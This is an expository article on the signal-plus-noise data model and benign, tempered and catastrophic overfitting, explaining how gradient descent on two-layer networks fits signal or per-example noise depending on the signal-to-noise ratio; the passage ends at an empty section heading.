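# The signal-plus-noise data model: how over-parameterised networks fit individual training points

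## What puzzle is the model meant to explain?

The signal-plus-noise model generates artificial data for studying how neural networks learn to classify. Each example combines a direction shared by its whole class (the signal) with a random vector unique to that example (the noise). Because researchers generate the data themselves, they know both parts and can calculate how much a trained network relies on each. Researchers were studying similar data models by 2019. In 2022, they proved the first theorems on when a neural network whose weights move far from their starting values can fit every training example of this kind and still predict well. Those theorems address an older puzzle about real networks.

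A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to fit n labelled examples. The training error is the share of those n examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest test error that any classifier could reach. It is above zero when the labels are partly random. For example, if every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, even a perfect classifier disagrees with one label in ten. A network is over-parameterised if its parameters can be set to fit any labelling of its training set.

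### Networks that fit random labels

The puzzle became widely known in 2017 through *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The paper tested several standard networks, mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One network was a reduced version of the Inception architecture with about 1.65 million parameters. Trained on the true labels, without any technique to discourage overfitting, it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the network again, changing nothing else. It still reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

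Random labels were not much harder to fit than true ones, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the labels, and this intermediate case matters most for what follows. The networks fitted the whole training set at every fraction, including the wrong labels, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction approached one. So a network could fit many wrong labels and still classify new images far better than chance.

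*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces the puzzle to work by Leo Breiman in 1995 and Peter Bartlett in 1998, well before today's kind of network existed.

### Why this conflicts with the classical view

Classical statistical learning theory concerns the gap between training error and test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains its central result in terms of capacity, which is how flexibly the whole class of classifiers that a learning method can return can fit any training sample. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data the training error is close to the test error for every classifier in the class at once, and the smaller the capacity, the less data this takes. The usual advice is therefore to avoid both a class with too little capacity, which misses real patterns, and one with too much, which begins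 to fit accidents of the sample, such as wrong labels, and so has a higher test error.

A network with far more parameters than examples appears to have too much capacity. The random-label experiment shows that gradient-based training can reach more than a small, simple part of what the architecture can express, because a method confined to a simple class could not have fitted random labels. Such a restriction therefore can't explain away the apparent excess capacity.

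When some labels are wrong, the difficulty doesn't depend on how one measures capacity. Suppose each label is wrong with probability p = 0.1, in both the training and test data. Every classifier then has a test error of at least 0.1. A classifier that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap between its test and training errors is at least 0.1, however large the training set is. A theorem that works by showing that this gap shrinks to zero cannot apply to such a classifier.

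None of this contradicts the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a guarantee that holds for all possible sources of data requires low capacity. A method with high capacity may still do well on particular sources. I think this is the most useful way to understand the apparent conflict. An explanation of why such a method does well has to include assumptions about the data, and the signal-plus-noise model is one attempt to provide them.

 

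Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that there is much of a puzzle. Wilson reproduces the same behaviour with a polynomial of order 150 whose higher powers carry heavier penalties. This polynomial follows simple patterns where they exist and can also fit purely random data. Wilson argues that older theory covers such cases if one weights classifiers by simplicity instead of counting them all equally. In the simplest bound of this kind, test error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the length of the classifier's shortest description relative to n, the number of training points.

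Wilson is right that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks, but the bound is weak where labels are wrong. A classifier that reproduces every wrong label must in effect contain a list of them. If a fraction p = 0.1 of the labels are wrong, that list requires about 0.33 nats of information per example, so the extra term in the bound is at least √(0.33/2), or about 0.40, however large n becomes. The bound is therefore consistent with a true test error close to 0.10 or close to 0.40.

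The question is still open in late 2026. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that independently trained networks that perfectly fit the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on unseen ones, so fitting the training set evidently leaves much of a network's behaviour undetermined.

### Benign, tempered and harmful overfitting

Interpolation means fitting every training label, wrong ones included. What it does to test error varies, and Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted the possibilities by what happens as n grows without limit:

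- Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the Bayes error.
- It is tempered if the test error settles above the Bayes error but below the error of random guessing.
- It is catastrophic if the test error approaches that of random guessing, which is 1/2 for two classes.

One familiar tempered method gives each new input the label of its nearest training example. If a fraction p of the training labels is wrong, the copied label is wrong about a fraction p of the time, and more data does not reduce this error rate.

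Harmful overfitting means interpolating the training data with a test error that exceeds the Bayes error by at least some constant. The term covers both tempered and catastrophic overfitting, and George, Murray and colleagues (2023) also use it this way in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*.

 

The word "benign" comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied, of all the linear rules that fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest norm. Its predictions can be close to optimal only if the directions unimportant for prediction far outnumber the examples. Roughly, the rule can then spread the effect of errors in the training data over so many directions that little of it reaches any new prediction. Linear regression is still the best-understood case, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the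 Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the theory as far less developed beyond it, even for linear classifiers.

Overfitting in real networks may not be benign at all. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to interpolation on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles) with some labels flipped to the wrong class. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as they added data, a pattern called tempered overfitting. This result does not refute the theorems on benign overfitting, which mostly concern a different limit. Mallinar and colleagues hold the input dimension d fixed while the number of training points n grows, whereas the theorems usually require d to be larger than n. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023), for instance, requires d to exceed n² by a logarithmic factor.

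### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a two-layer network of width m:

f(x) = a₁φ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + aₘφ(⟨wₘ, x⟩)

Each of the m neurons has a weight vector w, takes its inner product with the input x, and passes the result through a function φ. The usual choice is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights a are often fixed in advance, either with half positive and half negative or with random signs, so that training changes only the vectors w. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

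Training requires a smoother measure of error than a count of mistakes. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). It is about 0.69 when f(x) = 0, about 0.007 when y·f(x) = 5, and about 5 when y·f(x) = −5. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them a short step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Badly fitted examples influence these steps the most, but because the loss never reaches zero, well-fitted examples also continue to have some influence.

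In the kernel regime, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves like a linear model on features fixed before training. Huang and Deng (2026) also call this regime "lazy" in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. In feature learning, the weights move far enough to change the features. Frei and colleagues work outside the kernel regime, in that their network's weights are far from their starting values after a single step.

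Theorems about such networks rarely give exact constants. A = O(B) means that A is at most some constant times B once the quantities involved are large enough, and A = Ω(B) means that A is at least some constant times B. Under a condition such as d = Ω(n²), doubling the number of examples therefore requires about four times the dimension.

### Two facts about random vectors

Nearly all the analysis depends on how random vectors behave in high dimensions. Let ξ be a noise vector with d independent Gaussian entries, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

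The noise vector's length is close to σ√d. Its squared length is a sum of d terms that each average σ², so it averages σ²d, and with many terms the relative fluctuations are small. For d = 10,000 and σ = 1, the length is about 100. In a simulation of 100 such vectors, Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, found an average length of 100.03 and a variance of 0.52.

Two independent noise vectors are also almost perpendicular (near-orthogonal). Their inner product is a sum of d terms that are as often negative as positive, so the terms largely cancel and the total is typically about σ²√d in size. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, σ²d, gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is typically about 1/√d. For d = 10,000 the cosine is about 0.01, which puts the angle within about half a degree of a right angle. Wegner's simulated inner products had a variance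 of 9,799, close to the theoretical 10,000, which also gives a typical cosine of about 0.01.

Proofs require the cosine to be small for every pair of training examples, and the largest cosine is somewhat above the typical one. Among the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 vectors, the largest is around 0.04. George and colleagues call the requirement restrictive, though common in this line of work.

Near-orthogonality makes it easy to fit a training set without learning anything. Suppose we randomly label 100 noise vectors with d = 10,000 and σ = 1, multiply each vector by its label, and add the results to get w. We then classify a vector by the sign of its inner product with w. For a training example, its own vector contributes its squared length, about 10,000, with the correct sign. The other 99 vectors contribute about 100 each with random signs, which comes to roughly 1,000 in total. The correct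 term is about ten times larger, so w fits essentially every label. A new noise vector has no such term, so its inner product with w is a random total of about 1,000 that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The trick depends on d being much larger than n, because the total interference grows like √(nd) while the correct term stays at d. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes this as the starting point for its data model. A classifier that uses the signal and one that uses only the noise can both reach zero training error, but the first predicts new points well and the second predicts them at random. Test accuracy therefore depends on which one gradient descent finds.

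### Why artificial data

The answer cannot be checked directly on real photographs, because nobody knows which parts of an image are signal. The grass behind a horse might be incidental to one picture, or it might help to recognise horses in general. *A synthetic dataset for deep learning* (2019) makes the broader point that the distributions behind benchmark images are unknown, so experiments on those images cannot directly validate a theory that depends on the distribution.

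In the signal-plus-noise model, researchers choose the signal, the scale of the noise and the share of flipped labels. They therefore know the Bayes error exactly and can track how each neuron moves along the signal and along each example's noise throughout training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) includes solvable settings like this among its reasons for expecting a proper theory to emerge. However, the division into signal and noise is an assumption, which Cao and colleagues motivate with images made up of patches, only some of which are relevant to the label.

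## How is the data generated?

The signal is a fixed vector μ of d numbers. Each example has a true label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fresh noise vector ξ. The two main versions are the additive model, which sums yμ and ξ, and the patch model, which keeps them in separate parts of the input. Training uses a recorded label ỹ, which always equals y in the clean-label setting and equals −y with probability p in the flipped-label setting.

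### The additive model

In the additive model, the input is x = yμ + ξ. The two classes form clouds centred on μ and −μ, and the noise ξ determines where in its cloud each example falls. The same model underlies Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical method. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, used it to study linear classifiers that fit wrong labels. Frei and colleagues used nearly the same distribution to study neural networks.

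The noise is usually an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Chatterji and Long also allow other distributions if extreme values are about as rare as under a Gaussian. In one of their simulations, every input entry is +1 or −1. Each of the first 100 entries matches the true label with probability 0.7, the rest are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 5% of the labels are flipped. This corresponds to a μ with 100 entries of 0.4 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is 4. Each of the first 100 entries alone gets the true label wrong 30% of the time, but a majority vote of all 100 gets it wrong less than once in 10,000 examples.

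Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, loosened the conditions on the noise further for linear classifiers. Their noise vectors can differ in length between examples, and extreme entries can be much more common. Their proofs still depend on near-orthogonality, which requires more dimensions when extreme entries are common. d has to grow like n² if the fourth power of a noise entry has a bounded average, and like n^(8/3) if only the third power does.

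### The patch model

In the patch model, the input x = [yμ, ξ] consists of two patches of d numbers each. Cao and colleagues defined it with clean labels and noise exactly perpendicular to μ. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead used isotropic noise and flipped each label with probability p. They also chose at random which patch holds the signal. The order makes no difference to the networks in these papers because they apply the same weights to both patches and add the results.

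For example, let d = 4, μ = (2, 0, 0, 0) and σ = 1. Suppose the coin gives y = −1 and the noise is ξ = (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8).

- The additive input is −μ + ξ = (−1.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8).
- The patch input is [(−2, 0, 0, 0), (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8)].

Flipping the label changes the recorded label to +1 and leaves both inputs as they are.

Suppose the first noise entry had been 2.6 instead of 0.5. The additive input would begin with 0.6, so even someone who knew μ would wrongly guess +1. The signal patch would still be (−2, 0, 0, 0), so the patch input would still reveal the true label.

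### The lowest possible test error

That ambiguity gives the additive model with isotropic noise a Bayes error above zero even when all the labels are clean. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, give the exact error of any linear rule. If a rule predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, it gets the true label wrong with probability

Q(⟨w, μ⟩ / (σ‖w‖)),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The error is smallest when w points along μ, which gives Q(‖μ‖/σ). Nonlinear rules can't improve on this. The two clouds have the same round shape, so the likelier class is always the one with the nearer centre, and the sign of ⟨μ, x⟩ tells which centre is nearer. In the hand-drawn example ‖μ‖/σ = 2, and the error is about 2.3%. At ‖μ‖/σ = 4 it is about 0.003%.

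Flipped labels add to the measured error. Suppose each label is flipped with probability p and a classifier gets the true label wrong with probability e. The classifier disagrees with the recorded label when it is right and the label is flipped, or when it is wrong and the label is clean. The probability of disagreement is (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = p + (1 − 2p)e. With p = 0.1 and e = 0.023, this is about 11.8%.

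Subtracting from ξ its component along μ makes the noise perpendicular to the signal and removes the ambiguity. In the hand-drawn example, this sets the first noise entry to zero and turns the additive input into (−2, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8), whose first entry gives the true label exactly. The noise vector changes little in high dimension, because the component along μ is typically of size σ while the whole vector has length σ√d. For d = 10,000, the component is only about 1% as long as the vector. George and colleagues use perpendicular noise in the additive model partly because a perfect classifier then exists, so ambiguity in the data can't explain a trained network's errors on new data.

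In the patch model, the direction of the noise does not affect the Bayes error, because the signal patch always determines the true label.

| Version | Bayes error, clean labels | Bayes error, flipped labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive, isotropic noise | Q(‖μ‖/σ) | p + (1 − 2p)·Q(‖μ‖/σ) |
| Additive, perpendicular noise | 0 | p |
| Patch, either kind of noise | 0 | p |

In practice the first row is often close to the other two. Frei and colleagues use noise entries with a scale of about 1 and require ‖μ‖² to be at least a large constant times log n. Since Q(‖μ‖) is at most exp(−‖μ‖²/2), the ambiguous share of the data is then smaller than a power of 1/n, and the Bayes error is approximately p.

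Papers also differ in whether they flip the test labels, which matters when comparing their theorems. Kou and colleagues flip them, so the best possible test error in their setting is the flip probability p. George and colleagues flip only the training labels, as do Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, so the best possible test error in those two papers is zero. A test error of e in either of those papers becomes p + (1 − 2p)e when the test labels are also flipped.

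### What flipped labels require of a network

With clean labels and perpendicular noise, a classifier that uses only the signal interpolates the training data. Flipped labels change what interpolation requires, although Cao and colleagues say that adding them would not change their main message. If the signal patch is −μ and the recorded label is +1, any classifier that relies on the signal alone gets the example wrong. To fit it, the network has to use the noise vector, which is the only other information in the input. About pn of the training examples have flipped labels. Frei and colleagues name the need to fit wrong labels as a key difference between their setting and that of Cao and colleagues, where all labels are clean.

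Chatterji and Long, and later Frei and colleagues, let an adversary choose which examples to mislabel, as long as the overall probability of a wrong label stays below a small constant. The adversary could, for instance, mislabel examples in one region of the input space. Independent label flips with probability p are a special case.

### Fitting every label from the noise alone

The sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, fits every label only if d is much larger than n. Solving a system of equations for the weights instead requires only d > n.

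A weight vector w fits the recorded labels using only the noise if ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ = ỹᵢ for every training example i and ⟨w, μ⟩ = 0. These conditions are n + 1 linear equations in d unknowns. Random noise vectors are linearly independent with probability one, so a solution exists for every labelling whenever d is at least n + 1. For example, let d = 3, μ = (2, 0, 0), ξ₁ = (0, 2, 1) and ξ₂ = (0, 1, 1), with recorded labels +1 and −1. The solution is w = (0, 2, −3), which gives 4 − 3 = 1 on the first noise vector and 2 − 3 = −1 on the second.

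A two-layer ReLU network can compute this rule with two neurons, one with weights w and output weight +1, and the other with weights −w and output weight −1. Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, the network outputs ⟨w, ξ⟩ on a noise patch and zero on a signal patch. In the additive model, the same two neurons output ⟨w, yμ + ξ⟩, which again equals ⟨w, ξ⟩.

A new noise vector is independent of w, so this rule does no better than chance on new data, just like the sum of noise vectors. Its test error is exactly 1/2, despite a training error of zero.

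Karhadkar and colleagues observe that when d ≥ n in the additive model, the full training inputs are linearly independent, so for any choice of labels, some linear classifier fits them.

### Why the patches are separate

The patch model is closer to how convolutional networks treat images. Such a network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch and then combines the results. With two patches, a neuron with weights w and output weight a contributes

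a·[φ(⟨w, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩)]

to the output. In the additive model the same neuron contributes a·φ(⟨w, yμ⟩ + ⟨w, ξ⟩).

The patch model applies the activation φ to the signal and noise terms separately and then adds the results, whereas the additive model adds the terms first. Suppose ⟨w, yμ⟩ = 2 and ⟨w, ξ⟩ = −3, and φ is the ReLU. In the patch model the bracket is φ(2) + φ(−3) = 2, which preserves the full signal term. In the additive model the neuron computes φ(−1) = 0, so the noise makes it inactive and the signal has no effect on its output. This also affects training, because an example changes a ReLU neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it. In the additive model a single on-off state controls what the neuron learns about both the signal and that example's noise. In the patch model the signal and noise have their own on-off states, and one can track what the neuron learns about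 each with separate equations.

If φ were linear, the network would give the same output in the patch and additive models, because each filter w would compute ⟨w, yμ⟩ + ⟨w, ξ⟩ in both. Its output would depend only on the sum of the patches. With isotropic noise, the same points would therefore be ambiguous for this network as for a classifier in the additive model, even though the patch input is unambiguous.

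George and colleagues call patch data very different from their own additive data and mostly compare their results with other work on additive data. This seems right, because a theorem proved for one model doesn't automatically hold for the other, even with the same μ, σ and d. The patch model is easier to analyse, but it assumes that some part of the input is pure signal, which seems unlikely for a photograph.

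### The signal-to-noise ratio

A noise vector has length close to σ√d, so Cao and colleagues define

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d).

The SNR is 2/(1 × 2) = 1 in the hand-drawn example. The theorems usually concern much smaller values. With ‖μ‖ = 4, σ = 1 and d = 10,000, the noise is 25 times as long as the signal, so the SNR is 0.04.

The classes can be easy to tell apart even when the SNR is small. In the additive model with these numbers, the Bayes error for clean labels is still only 0.003%, because it depends on ‖μ‖/σ and not on d. Nearly all of the noise lies in directions that a classifier can ignore if μ is known. The hard part is finding μ from n examples. Multiplying each clean training input by its label and averaging the results gives μ plus an averaged noise vector of length about σ√(d/n). The signal is longer than this noise only if ‖μ‖ > σ√(d/n), or equivalently n·SNR² > 1. For n = 100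 and d = 10,000, the signal must be longer than 10σ.

The quantity n·SNR² is useful for comparing papers, because several of them state their assumptions in other terms. Wang and Thrampoulidis define a signal-to-noise ratio that equals ‖μ‖²/σ² for isotropic noise. This is d times the square of the SNR used here, so the example above has a ratio of 16 by their definition. They place the boundary between high and low ratios at d/n, which is equivalent to n·SNR² = 1.

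George and colleagues, and Karhadkar and colleagues, instead scale each input to a length of about 1:

x = √s·yv + √(1 − s)·u.

Here v is a fixed vector of length 1, u is a noise vector perpendicular to v with a length of 1 or very close to it, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the signal. The signal part has length √s and the noise part √(1 − s), so

SNR² = s/(1 − s), and s = SNR²/(1 + SNR²).

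For s = 0.01, the SNR is about 0.1005. When s is small, s and SNR² are nearly equal, so a condition on ns is nearly the same as a condition on n·SNR². George and colleagues gave every example noise of exactly the same length because their proof works by counting how often each example updates a neuron, and counting is enough only if all updates are of similar size.

The conversion also shows that the early theorems about flipped labels cover only signals that are weak in the sense of the averaging argument. Frei and colleagues require d to be at least a large constant times n‖μ‖², and Kou and colleagues have a similar condition, so both assume that n·SNR² is below a small constant. Hashimoto and colleagues tabulated the earlier results for linear classifiers and found that none of those with flipped labels covered signals with ‖μ‖² well above d/n (for σ = 1), although a stronger signal might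 seem to make the problem easier. Their paper gives bounds for that case.

### Earlier models and models with several signals

The additive model comes from statistics. The patch model is part of a line of work that used artificial data to explain particular behaviours of neural networks during training. Cao and colleagues cite several earlier models as similar to theirs.

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) uses an earlier data model to study why networks often predict better if training starts with a large learning rate and lowers it later. The learning rate is the length of the steps in gradient descent. The inputs have two parts, and in the simplest illustration 20% of the examples contain only the first part, 20% only the second, and 60% both. A straight boundary separates the classes in the first part, but there is so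 much noise that learning the boundary takes many examples. The second part has little noise and takes only three directions, which are nearly parallel. The middle direction belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, so no linear rule can separate the classes, but a network can memorise the directions quickly. With short steps from the start, the network learns the second part first. This already fits the examples that contain both parts, so the network has only the remaining 20% of the data from which to learn the first part. With long initial steps, it learns the first part from all 80% of the examples that contain it. Both parts carry information about the label, unlike the noise patch in the later model.

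Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, introduced multi-view data, in which each class has several signals. A car, for instance, might be recognisable by its wheels or its headlights. Their formal definition has k classes with two signals each, all perpendicular to one another, and each input has k² patches. A multi-view example contains both signals of its class at full strength, while a single-view example contains one at full strength and the other only weakly. Each patch also contains Gaussian noise and may contain small amounts of other classes' signals.

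They used this data to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. In their two-class example, 80% of the examples are multi-view and 20% are single-view. A network quickly learns one signal per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. It fits the other 10% through their noise, so it reaches 100% accuracy on the training data but only 90% on the test data. Another network may learn the other signals, so the average of enough networks covers them all. A single network can also learn all the signals if it is trained to reproduce the averaged outputs (knowledge distillation).

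The small traces of other classes are included to make the data hard for a linear classifier. With k = 100 there are 10,000 patches, and each can contain up to 0.001 of a wrong signal. A linear classifier adds these up to as much as 10, against a true signal of about 1. A suitable nonlinearity avoids this by suppressing small inputs. The basic patch model has no such traces, and a linear rule is enough to classify it.

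In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) adapted multi-view data to two classes to study data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. Each input has one patch containing y times one of several signals, one patch of strong noise, and background patches with weaker noise and small traces that point to the wrong class. Some signals are rarer than others, just as left-facing cows might be rarer in photographs than right-facing ones. A network can learn the common signals but fit the examples with rare signals using their noise. Augmentation that makes all the signals equally common can prevent this. With a single signal and no background patches, this distribution reduces to the patch model. Later variants keep the split between signal and noise, but some let the noise depend on the class, and others give each class two clusters on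 opposite sides of the origin, known as XOR data.

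## How does gradient descent divide its learning between the signal and the individual examples?

Cao and colleagues followed the weights of one particular network step by step to work out whether gradient descent fits clean patch data mainly through the signal μ or through the noise vectors. Both have little influence on the output at the start of training, and both gain influence as it proceeds. Whichever first becomes large enough to fit the training labels does so, which leaves little error to drive the other's growth.

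### The network and a single training step

The network has 2m neurons, in two halves of m each. Cao and colleagues fix the output weights at +1/m in one half and −1/m in the other, and train only the weight vectors w. Let j be the sign of a neuron's output weight. The neuron contributes

(j/m)·[φ(⟨w, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩)]

to the output f(x), where the activation is φ(z) = max(0, z)^q for some fixed q above 2. For q = 3, φ(0.1) is only 0.001, while φ(2) is 8. The slope of the activation is φ′(z) = q·z^(q−1) for positive z and zero otherwise, so it is also tiny near zero. A neuron therefore learns very slowly from any vector that its weights barely align with, and much faster once they align well.

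The starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with a small standard deviation σ₀, which keeps the output close to zero on every training example.

For each training example i, let

gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ·f(xᵢ))).

This is the steepness of the logistic loss at that example. It is 1/2 when the output is zero and about 0.007 when yᵢ·f(xᵢ) = 5, so it measures how much the example still influences training. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a neuron's weights by

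(η/nm)·j·[Σᵢ gᵢφ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩)·μ + Σᵢ gᵢyᵢφ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩)·ξᵢ].

The label yᵢ cancels out of the μ term because it appears there twice, once from the loss and once from the signal patch yᵢμ, and yᵢ² = 1. Every example whose signal patch activates a positive neuron therefore pushes that neuron towards +μ, whatever the example's class. The noise patch does not contain the label, so yᵢ remains in the second sum. An example pushes a positive neuron towards its own noise vector if its label is +1, and away from it if its label is −1.

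### Splitting the weights into signal and noise

Each step adds only multiples of μ and ξ₁, …, ξₙ to a neuron's weights w, so the total change in w is always a linear combination of these n + 1 vectors. With n = 100 and d = 10,000, 101 coefficients are enough to describe that change. In the 9,899 directions orthogonal to these vectors, the weights keep their random starting values.

Cao and colleagues write this as the signal-noise decomposition. If w₀ is the neuron's starting weight vector, then at any later step

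w = w₀ + jγ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖².

Each neuron has one signal coefficient γ and n noise coefficients ρ₁, …, ρₙ, all of which start at zero. The coefficients are unique because μ and the noise vectors are linearly independent with probability one.

Dividing by the squared lengths makes the coefficients easy to interpret. Training has changed the inner product ⟨w, μ⟩ by exactly jγ, because the noise in this version of the model is perpendicular to μ. It has changed ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ by only approximately ρᵢ, because the noise vectors are not exactly perpendicular to one another. Each of the other n − 1 examples adds an error of its own coefficient times a cosine of about 1/√d. If all these errors had the same sign, they would add up to about n/√d times the size of a typical coefficient. For n = 100, that worst case is as large as the coefficients when d = 10,000, and 1% of their size when d = 100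 million. The proof allows for the worst case, so it requires d to be well above n².

Matching the terms of the gradient step with the terms of the decomposition gives the update rules. At each step,

- γ changes by (η/nm)·‖μ‖²·Σᵢ gᵢφ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩),
- ρᵢ changes by (η/nm)·‖ξᵢ‖²·gᵢφ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩)·jyᵢ.

The rule for γ contains a sum over all the training examples. The rule for ρᵢ contains only example i.

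### Why the coefficients move in one direction only

Every factor in the first rule is positive or zero, so γ never decreases. In the second rule, only jyᵢ can be negative, and it never changes during training. So ρᵢ can only rise if example i belongs to the class that the neuron supports (yᵢ = j), and can only fall if it belongs to the other class.

The falling coefficients soon stop falling. If a positive neuron starts with ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ = 0.1 for an example with label −1, training pushes ρᵢ down until the inner product is close to zero. The slope φ′ vanishes there, so the example's noise has almost no further effect on the neuron. Cao and colleagues prove that a falling coefficient never goes much further below zero than the size of the starting inner products, apart from the small error of order n/√d. The rising coefficients can become much larger, but their upper bound grows only logarithmically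 with the number of training steps, because gᵢ shrinks exponentially as the output on example i increases.

Similarly, whether a neuron learns the signal depends on its initial alignment with it. A positive neuron with ⟨w, μ⟩ = 0.1 responds only to the signal patches of the positive class, since ⟨w, −μ⟩ is negative and gives a slope of zero. Its alignment with μ grows, which increases the slope and speeds up further growth. A positive neuron that starts at −0.1 responds to the signal patches of the negative class instead. These patches also push it towards +μ, but this brings the inner product closer to zero, where the slope vanishes, so the neuron slows down and never becomes useful. With enough neurons in each half, some almost certainly start on the side that lets them learn the signal.

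Earlier proofs of this kind tracked the inner products. Cao and colleagues say the advantage of the coefficients is that they are monotone. The inner product ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ can rise and fall during training because the noise of all the other examples affects it slightly, whereas a signal coefficient that reaches 2 stays at 2 or above for the rest of training.

### Which coefficient grows first

While all the coefficients are small, the output is close to zero and every gᵢ is about 1/2, so the growth equations are simple enough to solve by hand. The calculation below omits the small errors that the full proof has to control.

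Consider a positive neuron, and let A = ⟨w, μ⟩ and B = ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ for some training example i with label +1. Suppose that both are positive at the start. About n/2 examples push the neuron along μ, each with gᵢ ≈ 1/2, so per step

A grows by about (ηq‖μ‖²/4m)·A^(q−1).

Only example i pushes along ξᵢ, whose squared length is about σ²d, so

B grows by about (ηqσ²d/2nm)·B^(q−1).

The updates for the signal and for an individual example's noise both have the form "z grows by c·z^(q−1) per step", and the solution depends heavily on the starting value. With q = 3, 1/z falls by about c at each step, so a value that starts at 0.02 needs about 49/c steps to reach 1. With the same c, a value that starts at 0.01 has only reached about 0.02 by then, so the ratio between the two has grown from two to about fifty.

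This kind of growth was known before the patch model. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020) found that one stage of training in a different problem approximately adds a multiple of v³ to each weight v, so weights that start larger grow faster. The paper compares this to the power method, an algorithm that finds the dominant direction of a matrix or tensor by repeated multiplication. Kou and colleagues point out that the proof by Cao and colleagues depends on this kind of growth, because it tracks only the leading neurons and works only if they outgrow the rest.

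For general q, a small starting value z₀ takes about 1/(c(q−2)·z₀^(q−2)) steps to reach order one. A random weight vector with entries of scale σ₀ has an inner product of typical size σ₀‖μ‖ with the signal, and σ₀σ√d with a noise vector. Substituting these starting values gives

- time for the signal: about 4m / (ηq(q−2)·σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q),
- time for the noise: about 2nm / (ηq(q−2)·σ₀^(q−2)·(σ√d)^q).

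The learning rate, the width and the scale of the starting weights cancel when one time is divided by the other. The noise takes

½·n·(‖μ‖/(σ√d))^q = ½·n·SNR^q

times as long as the signal. Up to constants, the signal comes first if n·SNR^q is well above 1, and the noise comes first if it is well below 1.

The factor n reflects the number of examples that share the signal. When the noise vectors are longer than μ, the noise benefits from larger squared lengths in the update rules, which account for two of the q powers of SNR, and from a larger starting value, which accounts for the other q − 2.

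When q = 3, n = 1,000 and the SNR is 0.2, a noise vector is five times as long as the signal. This gives the noise a factor of 25 from the squared length and a factor of 5 from the starting value, for a combined advantage of 125. The signal has an advantage of 1,000 from the number of examples. The ratio of the signal's advantage to the noise's is n·SNR³ = 8, so the network learns the signal first. At an SNR of 0.05, the noise is 20 times as long as the signal and its advantage is 400 × 20 = 8,000. The ratio falls to 0.125, so the network learns the noise first.

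These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which are large in the proof. For q = 3, the full condition for learning the signal requires n·SNR³ to exceed 4,096 times several logarithms, and the condition for fitting the noise is also much stricter than 0.125. Neither example satisfies its condition, so the theorems do not cover them, though they still illustrate the mechanism. When q = 3, the theorem also requires d to be of order m⁴n⁴, which is at least a trillion for n = 1,000.

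Gradient descent fails at an SNR of 0.05 even though the data contain enough information to find the signal. The signal patch is exactly μ or −μ in every example, so comparing two inputs patch by patch would reveal it. Simple averaging would also work, since it requires n·SNR² to be above 1 and the value here is 2.5. Gradient descent on this network needs a stronger signal because an activation with q = 3 magnifies the noise's initial advantage.

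### How the activation moves the boundary

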